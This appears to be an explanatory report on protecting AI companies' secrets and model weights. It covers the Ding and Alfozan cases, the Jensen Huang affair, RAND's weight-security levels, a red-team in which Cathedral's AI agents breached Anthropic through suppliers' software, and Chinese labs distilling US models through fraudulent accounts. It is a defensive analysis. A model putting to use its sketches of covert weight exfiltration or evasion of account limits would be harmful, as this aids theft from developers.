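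The main difficulty was that Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in working with the Chinese state came from the following autumn. In November 2023 he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang might invest 10 million yuan. He applied to the Shanghai talent programme late that year. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent during the uploads from such later conduct.

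Prosecutors answered that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, after he had met the state-owned companies, was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was already complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the December download was a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with "a few sentences".

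The ruling is therefore narrower than it sounds. Chhabria did not rule out that Ding wanted to help the Chinese government, and the result might have been different if prosecutors had presented the December download to the jury as a separate theft. The poor quality of the plan also weakened their case. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which makes a state operation seem less likely.

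In April 2025, he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the espionage charges go to trial and later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

After the verdict, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said Ding stole "on behalf of China's government". Anyone repeating either statement now should also mention the August ruling.

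### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The theft counts alone carried a theoretical maximum of 70 years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in compensation for losses, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

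In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus investment funds and a related company. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that a 2023 law requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, major thefts of American trade secrets. The government did not need the espionage convictions to impose these sanctions. Its accusation that MiraclePlus took part in or supported the theft is somewhat at odds with the trial, where prosecutors portrayed MiraclePlus as one of the organisations Ding had deceived.

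### Theft between American rivals

A trade secret case can be serious without involving a foreign state. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car programme who later became an Uber executive, pleaded guilty to one of 33 theft counts in a deal with prosecutors. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay about $756,000 in compensation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

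Levandowski's sentence was one and a half times as long as Ding's, and his compensation order was about four times as large. Two cases with different judges and evidence can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a thief who helps a domestic competitor may be punished at least as heavily as one who takes his plans to China. Companies can also sue, as happened to Nvidia in 2023, so many disputes between rivals probably never reach a criminal court.

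### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, as an engineer in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden it in toilet paper. OpenAI worked out that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.

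Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and business deals, and to meet government officials. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, but that alone would prove little, since many employees walk past conference rooms.

Footage from after the discovery may link Alfozan to a device far more directly than the earlier footage does. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* includes an image dated 5 October that, according to its caption, shows him planting a hidden recorder. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes hidden-camera footage of him allegedly checking one. Prosecutors also allege that he set up the recorder so that it would not appear in the television's settings.

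OpenAI identified Alfozan as the person responsible, reported him to the FBI and fired him. Agents arrested him on 9 October, about nine days after the discovery. The complaint, which the court unsealed four days later, accuses him of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. It does not accuse him of trade secret theft or of acting for a foreign government.

Senior officials nevertheless described the arrest in terms of foreign spying. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American technology from "foreign threats", and FBI director Kash Patel called this work one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. They may know more than is in the complaint. But officials were also confident that Ding had worked for China's government, and the judge later found the evidence too weak.

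### How strong is the Saudi connection?

Prosecutors described the alleged connection mainly in a memo they filed in October to keep Alfozan in jail. The memo describes frequent WhatsApp messages between him and an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family in 2025 and 2026. The royal wanted Alfozan to join a new AI project in Saudi Arabia and wrote in May that the country needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors take to mean he agreed. When the royal asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said he would wait until his shares vested.

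Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", which he last edited on 13 September. It allegedly listed finding a flat, finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son. He was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket on 12 October, for parental leave. Prosecutors say that after his arrest, a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to fly there.

Most of this would also fit an engineer who was planning to move home for a better job. Governments recruit AI researchers openly, and someone with a new baby might well leave the return date open. The messages ABC News describes include no request for recordings or secrets. These explanations don't account for why anyone would hide a recorder behind a television, though an employee could want to overhear executives for reasons unrelated to a government.

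The payments are harder to explain as ordinary recruitment. The Saudi consulate offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help fund Alfozan's release, according to a WIRED report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). A government might do this for a spy, but also for a well-connected citizen in trouble abroad.

### In and out of jail

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The defence tried again in November, saying in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Prosecutors objected that the defence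 was wrongly treating their investigation as finished.

Tse agreed on 24 November to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse cited a lack of evidence that Alfozan had been spying for the Saudi government. That reasoning is encouraging for the defence, but a bail decision mostly concerns whether the accused will return to court, and it does not bind a jury.

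Prosecutors asked a judge the next day to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him a reason to flee. His lawyer replied that Alfozan was following all the conditions, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The court was due to hear the request on 3 December, and it is unclear whether he has had to return to jail.

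### What the employers found, and what the FBI added

| | Ding and Google | Alfozan and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Convicted of theft; appealing | Charged with interception; pleaded not guilty |
| Time before discovery | About 19 months for the first upload | About two days for the first recorder |
| Found by the employer | Uploads in its logs, footage of the badge trick | The recorder, footage of Alfozan near the room |
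| Found by federal investigators | More than 500 confidential files in his private account | Alleged messages with a Saudi royal, notes about moving |
| Proof that anyone else received secrets | None offered at trial | Not part of the charge |

In both cases, company staff made the first discovery, and the FBI then added evidence that the staff had no power to collect. Reporting early helped both companies, particularly because each man had a one-way ticket out of the country.

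The difference in speed doesn't prove that OpenAI's security is better than Google's was. Somebody can find a recorder behind a television, whereas copying a file leaves the original where it was. The two days also apply only to a recorder that OpenAI found, and nobody can say how long an undiscovered one might last.

The harm to Google remains disputed. Government experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to develop. The defence said he never used them. Zhisuan had only two full-time employees and one part-time employee besides Ding in late 2023, so it was far from being able to build such a machine. But a court can't rule out that other copies exist, and anyone who has one could still use it. The compensation order probably reflects Google's expenses more than the value of its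 designs, so it is a poor guide to the damage.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not cover conversations that a microphone in a conference room could pick up, such as what executives said there about future products or their dealings with the government.

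## What does the Jensen Huang case show about protecting executives?

Security staff have very little control over whom a chief executive sees in private, even though they can lock an engineer out of a file. US officials reportedly believe that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who was close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang but not related to him, worked for Chinese intelligence. Nobody has proved it, and Jensen Huang has been chief executive again since 23 November. It is unclear whether Nvidia's security staff could have done anything about the relationship, because there is no public account of what they knew.

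### From the admission to the return

On the weekend of 7-8 November 2026, Huang messaged Nvidia's employees that he had had an extramarital affair. Reporters soon connected him with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, according to *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims?* (Cameron, 2026). Nvidia opened an investigation with help from one of the country's largest law firms. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company and Huang had inflated the share price by concealing the affair.

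Tuddenham reports that Nvidia's board said it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or company secrets. The board made the statement within about a week of Huang's message, when the investigation can't have got very far. It probably meant that it had seen no evidence of a loss, which is weaker than ruling one out.

Huang resigned around 12 November and was out of the job for 11 days, according to Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*. During that time he wrote online that he would be "honored" to come back, and the board replied that it did not intend to reinstate him. Days later it reinstated him. President Trump had called for Huang's return as recently as the night before, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said. The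 board said it reinstated Huang because the US government's input had left it confident that he posed no national security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*.

### Why Megaspeed matters

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres and rents out their computing power. It has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a New York Times report that Cameron relays. Its purchases ended in mid-2025, so it apparently spent it all in about a year.

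American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. A buyer in another country can get around the controls by sending the chips on to China or by letting Chinese developers use them over the internet. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, raised both possibilities when Huang testified there on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

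The Justice Department is criminally investigating possible export violations involving Megaspeed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips turned up in late November at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, the company did not divert chips to China.

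A Chinese agent close to Huang might therefore have wanted his help more than his secrets. For example, he could make sure Nvidia kept supplying chips to a questionable customer, or find out what officials knew about that customer. The board's assurance about company secrets would not cover such favours.

### How firm is each claim?

| Claim | Main basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Huang had an extramarital affair | His message to staff | Admitted |
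| He had a relationship with Alice Huang | His statement to Congress | Admitted, though he did not explicitly call it an affair |
| Chinese intelligence recruited her | US officials, through the press | Reported; China denies espionage |
| She obtained Nvidia's secrets | No published evidence | Huang denies giving her any |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | A criminal investigation and press reports | Not proved; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |

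Huang's written statement acknowledged his relationship with Alice Huang and separately apologised for "my affairs". But many news reports merge the first two rows and say that he admitted an affair with her.

The claim that she was a spy comes from intelligence that is not public. US officials believe that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, recruited her, and surveillance reportedly showed her passing information to Beijing, according to Ma. But Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy.

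### What Huang and his top lawyer told Congress

Two House committees questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). He said he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy. Accounts differ on how firmly he denied giving her secrets. He said he never did, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026), whereas Stanciuc writes that he does not believe he ever did. The weaker denial allows that he may have told her something valuable without realizing it.

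Huang testified that he was in "sporadic" contact with Alice Huang from late 2023 until a few months ago, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority also wrote there that she had "unmonitored access" to his phone and computer in China at least once, and that the devices held confidential business information. Three days later, in *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the majority wrote only that she "could have had access" to them. The later wording is safer because she could have been alone with the devices without using them.

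The committee counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". Huang could not recall, for example, whether he currently held a security clearance or whether he had told the government about his affairs while he held one. The chairmen accuse him of "willful blindness". But the 260 answers came over 12 hours, about one every three minutes, and lawyers usually advise witnesses not to guess under oath, so the count alone is poor evidence that he was hiding something.

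Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified the next day. Jensen Huang had told lawmakers that the buck stopped with Teter, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026). Teter described a 2025 meeting where Alice Huang, a Megaspeed lawyer, Jensen Huang and two other senior Nvidia executives discussed a Singapore government investigation of Alice Huang, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

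Teter had not been at the meeting, but he understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, then asked US export enforcement officials about their own investigation of the company. They replied that it would be "highly unusual" to tell him.

Lawmakers asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. He answered that one "must consider the possibility", which is well short of an accusation. He also believes that Huang withheld information from him, which is partly why he has "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement.

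In October 2025 Teter ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed. He testified that he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Huang had testified that he learned of the block "quite a bit later". Both men were under oath, and at least one of them is wrong, though after a year that could be an honest mistake. If Teter is right, Jensen Huang stayed in touch with Alice Huang for months after learning that Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed.

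While Huang was visiting Beijing with Trump's business delegation in May 2026, she asked for a job in Nvidia's government affairs work in China but did not get it. The House committee says she asked a group of employees, but The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia lawyer contradicts CEO, says former Megaspeed executive sought job* reports that she asked Huang himself.

### Whom did the government warn?

Jensen Huang told Congress that he never received a defensive intelligence briefing about Alice Huang. In such a briefing, US officials privately warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them.

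Unnamed sources have told reporters that the warnings went to other people:

- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces export controls, was among them, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Cameron describes the warning as a classified memo that drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and an inquiry into Megaspeed.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump about the affair in May, on the flight to a summit in China, according to Stauffer (2026), in *Rubio Briefed Lutnick on Nvidia CEO’s Alleged Affair With Chinese Spy*.
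- Trump heard at least twice that she was reporting to Chinese intelligence, according to New York Times sources in Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026). Trump says nobody ever flagged her as a possible spy.

If Stauffer's sources are right, the president learned of the affair on his way to the visit during which Alice Huang approached Nvidia for a job.

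Officials could have had sensible reasons for not warning Huang. He might have revealed the surveillance by confronting her, and the government was investigating a company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. But if officials deliberately chose not to warn him, they left him to judge her without knowing what the government knew.

### What did Nvidia's security staff know?

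Neither Nvidia nor the committees have said whether the company's security staff knew about the relationship or raised it with anyone. DiMolfetta reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, but it is not known whether any US agency contacted Nvidia's staff about Alice Huang.

We therefore can't conclude that they missed her. They may have warned Huang, and he may have ignored them. He may also have kept the relationship from them, which would not be hard because he can send his bodyguards home. The 16 people Nvidia hired for counterintelligence in 2026 arrived at least two years after the contact began.

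Michael Evanoff, the security chief at Verkada, advises executives to take loaner phones and laptops to countries with a history of corporate espionage, and to keep all personal and company information off them. If the House committee is right about what was on the devices Huang had in China, he wasn't following that advice. But Nvidia's staff may have offered him a blank laptop, and he may have turned it down.

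Teter and at least two other senior executives at Nvidia knew in 2025 that Singapore was investigating Alice Huang. AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports Teter's testimony that the employees who check new customers had looked at Megaspeed and weren't worried by its lack of revenue or its ownership. A counterintelligence team is supposed to connect facts like these, but it can only do so if the lawyers and sales staff pass them on, and it isn't clear whether anyone at Nvidia did.

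### Why security staff can't overrule the boss

A corporate security chief usually reports to another executive, such as the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive. If the security team suspects an engineer, it can have his access withdrawn the same afternoon, but if it suspects the chief executive's lover, it has to persuade the chief executive, who controls its budget and can dismiss its leader. He can also ignore the warning and continue the relationship.

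Even Nvidia's board, which has the power to dismiss Huang, found it hard to keep him out. Current and former employees, investors and Elon Musk supported his return, and the president demanded it. Nvidia's shares opened 33 percent higher on the day of the announcement. If a security manager had asked the directors to restrict Huang in 2025, they would have had to upset a man of that standing over a relationship that might have been harmless.

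Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, thinks warnings also tend to come too late. He told Fortune that an approach may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely starts with a request for company secrets. By the time a security professional speaks up, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". O'Neill wants companies to teach executives how manipulation works, and to give other people a way to intervene when the boss won't listen.

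O'Neill has investigated a boss himself. In early 2001 the FBI had him work as an assistant to Robert Hanssen, a senior agent who was spying for Russia, to collect evidence against Hanssen. It worked because O'Neill actually reported to people Hanssen did not control. A company investigator who suspects the chief executive has no such people to report to except the board.

Most companies ignore this risk, according to a former security chief of the Dutch company ASML, though this is one person's impression and not a count. Many do guard against physical danger. About 38 percent of S&P 500 companies paid for security for at least some executives in 2025, up from 28 percent in 2023, according to figures that Tuddenham cites. Spending rose after a gunman killed the UnitedHealthcare executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. But bodyguards are there to stop strangers, and they won't stop someone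 the chief executive has invited to dinner.

### Training and travel rules

Training is the easiest remedy to introduce because it doesn't require accusing anyone. O'Neill's warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually quickly, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets.

Most of these also describe people who aren't spies. A customer spending billions of dollars on chips will keep asking when they will arrive and will want to meet whoever can speed up delivery. A lover in an affair will usually want to keep it secret. An executive who knows the whole list could therefore still see nothing strange.

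Basic training might still have helped Huang. He told the House committee that he was not aware of Chinese intelligence's interest in his technology, or of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying. He also did not recall whether he had received the training that normally comes with a security clearance.

Travel rules depend less on an executive's judgement. Evanoff recommends a briefing before each foreign trip on what the executive can and can't disclose. He also wants executives to vary their routines, especially at home, so that they are harder to follow. A blank laptop is safe whether or not the person in the room is a spy, so nobody has to work out which is true. But it doesn't protect what the executive remembers, and the executive has to agree to carry it.

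### Going over the chief executive's head

A company could give its security chief the right to take a concern about the chief executive to a committee of independent directors without the chief executive's permission. Accountants already have a similar option. A 2002 federal law requires the audit committees of companies listed on American stock exchanges to set up a way for employees to report accounting problems confidentially, so an accountant who suspects the chief executive of fraud doesn't have to report it to him.

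The directors could ask whether the chief executive had a personal tie to a customer and, if he did, keep him out of decisions about that customer. They would not need to decide whether anyone was a spy, which even the Justice Department had not managed to do in this case. Under such a rule, Jensen Huang should not have attended the 2025 meeting about Alice Huang's troubles in Singapore, whether or not she was a spy.

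This right would be of little use if the directors were the chief executive's friends or told him who had complained, because a security chief who used it might then lose their job. Someone with a grudge could also misuse it, so the directors would need to see some evidence before they acted.

Outside investigators depend less on the chief executive. A law firm like the one Nvidia hired can question him without worrying about promotion. But the company pays the firm, and the firm can't read classified intelligence or force outsiders to talk. It also can't read messages that no longer exist, and the House committee reports that Huang routinely deletes his. Many people delete messages for ordinary reasons. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter. The Justice Department, which can compel evidence, has subpoenaed the company as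 a witness, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Nvidia's internal investigation was apparently still going on when Huang got his job back. Trump said that day that it should continue, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). The investigators are now examining a company that Huang runs again, so it matters whether they report to him or to the directors.

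### How much should an executive have to disclose?

An affair between adults is normally their own business. California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, lists privacy as a right in its constitution, and the state's courts apply that right to private companies as well as to the government. Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of Huang's harshest critics, was more interested in Nvidia's chip sales to China. She said in her opening statement at the Senate hearing that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with".

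A security department that vetted every friend of the chief executive would drive good candidates away from the job. It would also compile a file on his marriage, debts and embarrassments that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. A rule aimed only at Chinese friends would treat many innocent people as suspects, and a Chinese agency could get around it by recruiting an American.

A more reasonable rule would make executives disclose any close relationship with someone who works for a customer, supplier or competitor. Companies have good reason to want this even without the threat of espionage, because an executive may favour a lover's employer. The rule would apply to people of every nationality, and it would have covered Alice Huang while she worked at Megaspeed. It would miss a spy whose cover job was unrelated to the company's business, such as a tennis coach.

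People with security clearances face a stricter rule and must report close foreign contacts to the government. But those reports do not go to the company's board, so directors may not know about a relationship that an executive has properly declared.

All these rules depend on the executive telling the truth, and someone hiding an affair from his family has a strong reason to hide it from his employer too. He might be more willing to tell a director if the usual consequence were losing his say over one customer's account rather than his job. If he told a director early, a spy would also have less to threaten him with.

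## Can these teams keep the AI models themselves from being stolen or copied?

Counterintelligence teams can only partly protect the models. They can make it harder for a spy to recruit someone with access to a model's weights. They can catch some researchers who take documents to a rival, but they can't stop anyone from remembering what they learned. They can do least about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers, because the competitor can sign up as a customer and needs no help from inside the company.

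### What makes weights hard to steal

Weights are files, so engineers do most of the work of protecting them. The files are very large, which makes them slow to send. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and sending it over a 100-megabit connection takes about 22 hours. These figures are illustrative, because AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models.

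A company can make the theft much slower by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights, but it can't cut those computers off completely if they also send answers to customers. If the computers send out four megabytes of text a second and a thief hides stolen data in one percent of that traffic, copying the model would take about 290 days, by which time the company might have replaced it. The thief could halve the time by storing each weight less precisely, which would make the stolen model somewhat worse.

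These limits don't stop someone from carrying a model out on a disk. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so the company also has to control who enters the data centre and what they can plug in.

Encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored or in transit, because a stolen file is unreadable without the key. But chips need the unencrypted weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls the computers running it, or an employee who can obtain the key, may get a usable copy. Some newer chips keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, which leaves fewer places to steal it from.

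The number of people with access matters because a spy needs only one of them. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working for a spy in any given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. With 50, it falls to about five percent. If two of those 50 had to approve every copy, a spy would need two recruits, and the chance of that would be about 0.1 percent. The real risk would be higher, since a spy who had recruited one engineer could ask him to suggest a friend.

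Counterintelligence staff are most useful here. They can get to know 50 people well enough to notice when one is in trouble, which is hardly possible with 1,000. But engineering managers decide how many people need access. Many weights are also stored in cloud companies' data centres, and an AI lab can't investigate those companies' employees as it can its own.

### Could the companies withstand a state?

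The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The report describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort | $10,000 |
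| 3 | A major criminal group or a disloyal employee | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND thought that no AI company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would probably require government help. This is because a company that could stop a criminal gang with a $1 million budget might still lose to an intelligence service willing to spend $1 billion.

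In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on outgoing data. Anthropic said the measures were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company. They also did not cover employees whom a state had recruited or coerced, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic therefore did not promise to withstand the attacks for which a company most needs a counterintelligence team.

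It hired 33 people in 2026, perhaps partly to close that gap. But when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that a company could not yet stop the most capable states.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires stronger security for models that reach a "High" level of risk. The April 2025 version organised its protections by type, such as access restrictions and audits, rather than by the type of attacker they were meant to stop. This makes it harder to tell whether OpenAI expected to keep out a determined state.

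### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

None of the 2026 cases involving Anthropic, OpenAI or Google includes a confirmed theft of model weights. The secrets Leon Ding took from Google were about supercomputers. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer accused of hiding a recorder had improperly accessed weights. Anthropic says nobody reached its weights in a security test described below.

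That is weak evidence that no theft has happened. An intelligence service with a stolen model would have good reason to keep its use secret, and the company that built it might never find out.

Some models have leaked, though the two described here were not the best of their day. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases, someone with permission to have the weights apparently leaked them, a risk that vetting and access limits are supposed to reduce.

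### Why know-how is harder to keep

A researcher who has spent three years at an AI lab may remember which of twenty approaches to a problem worked. If she moves to a rival, she can help it avoid the other nineteen, even if she takes no files. She may not even be able to tell which parts of her knowledge are her old employer's secrets and which are general skill.

The law lets her move to a competitor. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia all have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for one. Under federal trade secret law, a court can't bar someone from a new job just because of what they know. The reasoning is that skill and experience belong to the worker, who would otherwise be tied to one employer for life.

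Documents are different because they belong to the company, and copying them leaves traces that it can show to a court. A person who uses a former employer's secret method can break the law even if she only memorized it. But the company would have to prove that the rival got the idea from her and not from a published paper or the rival's own experiments, which is usually very difficult.

A security team can check what departing employees have downloaded recently and remind them of what they agreed to keep confidential. It can also notice if five people from one project leave for the same start-up. Compartmentation limits how much each of them knows. Beyond these measures, the company's best protection is probably for managers to give researchers reasons to stay.

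Know-how can also leak from systems much less guarded than the weights. According to Huxiu, the hacker who got into OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023 stole details of how its technology worked without reaching the systems where the company trained and stored its models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, later warned the board in a memo that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets.

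### What Cathedral's test of Anthropic showed

The most recent example is the security company Cathedral's test, which The Washington Post reported on 26 October 2026. Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's meeting notes, pay details and internal messages through other companies' software.

Anthropic says the agents did not reach its code, its weights or its customers' conversations with Claude (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). A spokesperson said Anthropic's monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. The company has no evidence that anyone else used the same weaknesses.

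The "12 hours" figure may make the break-in sound easier than it was. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to get into Anthropic's own software and gave up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, Anthropic's systems held up better than its suppliers' did. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

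Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the test. Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors. Cathedral, which is only months old, sells security and has contracts with at least three federal agencies. Its investors value it at $1.4 billion. Cathedral's report was still a draft, and no independent party has confirmed either company's account of the severity.

Even by Anthropic's account, the test is a bad sign for protecting know-how. A transcript of researchers discussing what went wrong with a training run could be worth a lot to a competitor. Anthropic's monitoring caught "some" of the activity, so it presumably missed the rest, and a spy would not have reported the break-in. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind.

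The people who choose Anthropic's suppliers, check their security and decide what to store with them could have prevented it, but an investigator who interviews staff could not.

### Distillation through the front door

In distillation, a new model learns to answer similar questions in a similar way to the original. It isn't an exact copy, and it may pick up some abilities much better than others.

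On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026). The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and used intermediaries to get around the American labs' restrictions.

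The agencies were unusually specific. They listed the models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek allegedly used 12: five versions of ChatGPT, four of Claude, two of Gemini and xAI's Grok 4. Moonshot allegedly used 18, including Fable 5, then the most advanced model Anthropic sold to the public.

The labs had made similar accusations months earlier. In February, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described one attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities.

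It is hard to say how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. At an average of 1,000 tokens each, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, only about 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for the main training of its V3 model.

But a small number of good examples can improve a model considerably in the later stages of training. In January 2025 DeepSeek published an experiment in which it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model, and they became much better at reasoning. Sixteen million is 20 times as many. A large benefit is therefore plausible, but we can't determine from the scale alone how much of any Chinese model's ability came from American answers rather than its developers' own work.

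### How the accused have replied

In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of distilling American models. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed those earlier accusations as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The embassy speaks for the Chinese government, not for the six companies.

DeepSeek denied part of the charge in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text written by OpenAI's models, as much of the web does. The denial came a year before the agencies' accusations and covers only one of the models in dispute. Outsiders cannot easily check it because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

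### Is distillation espionage?

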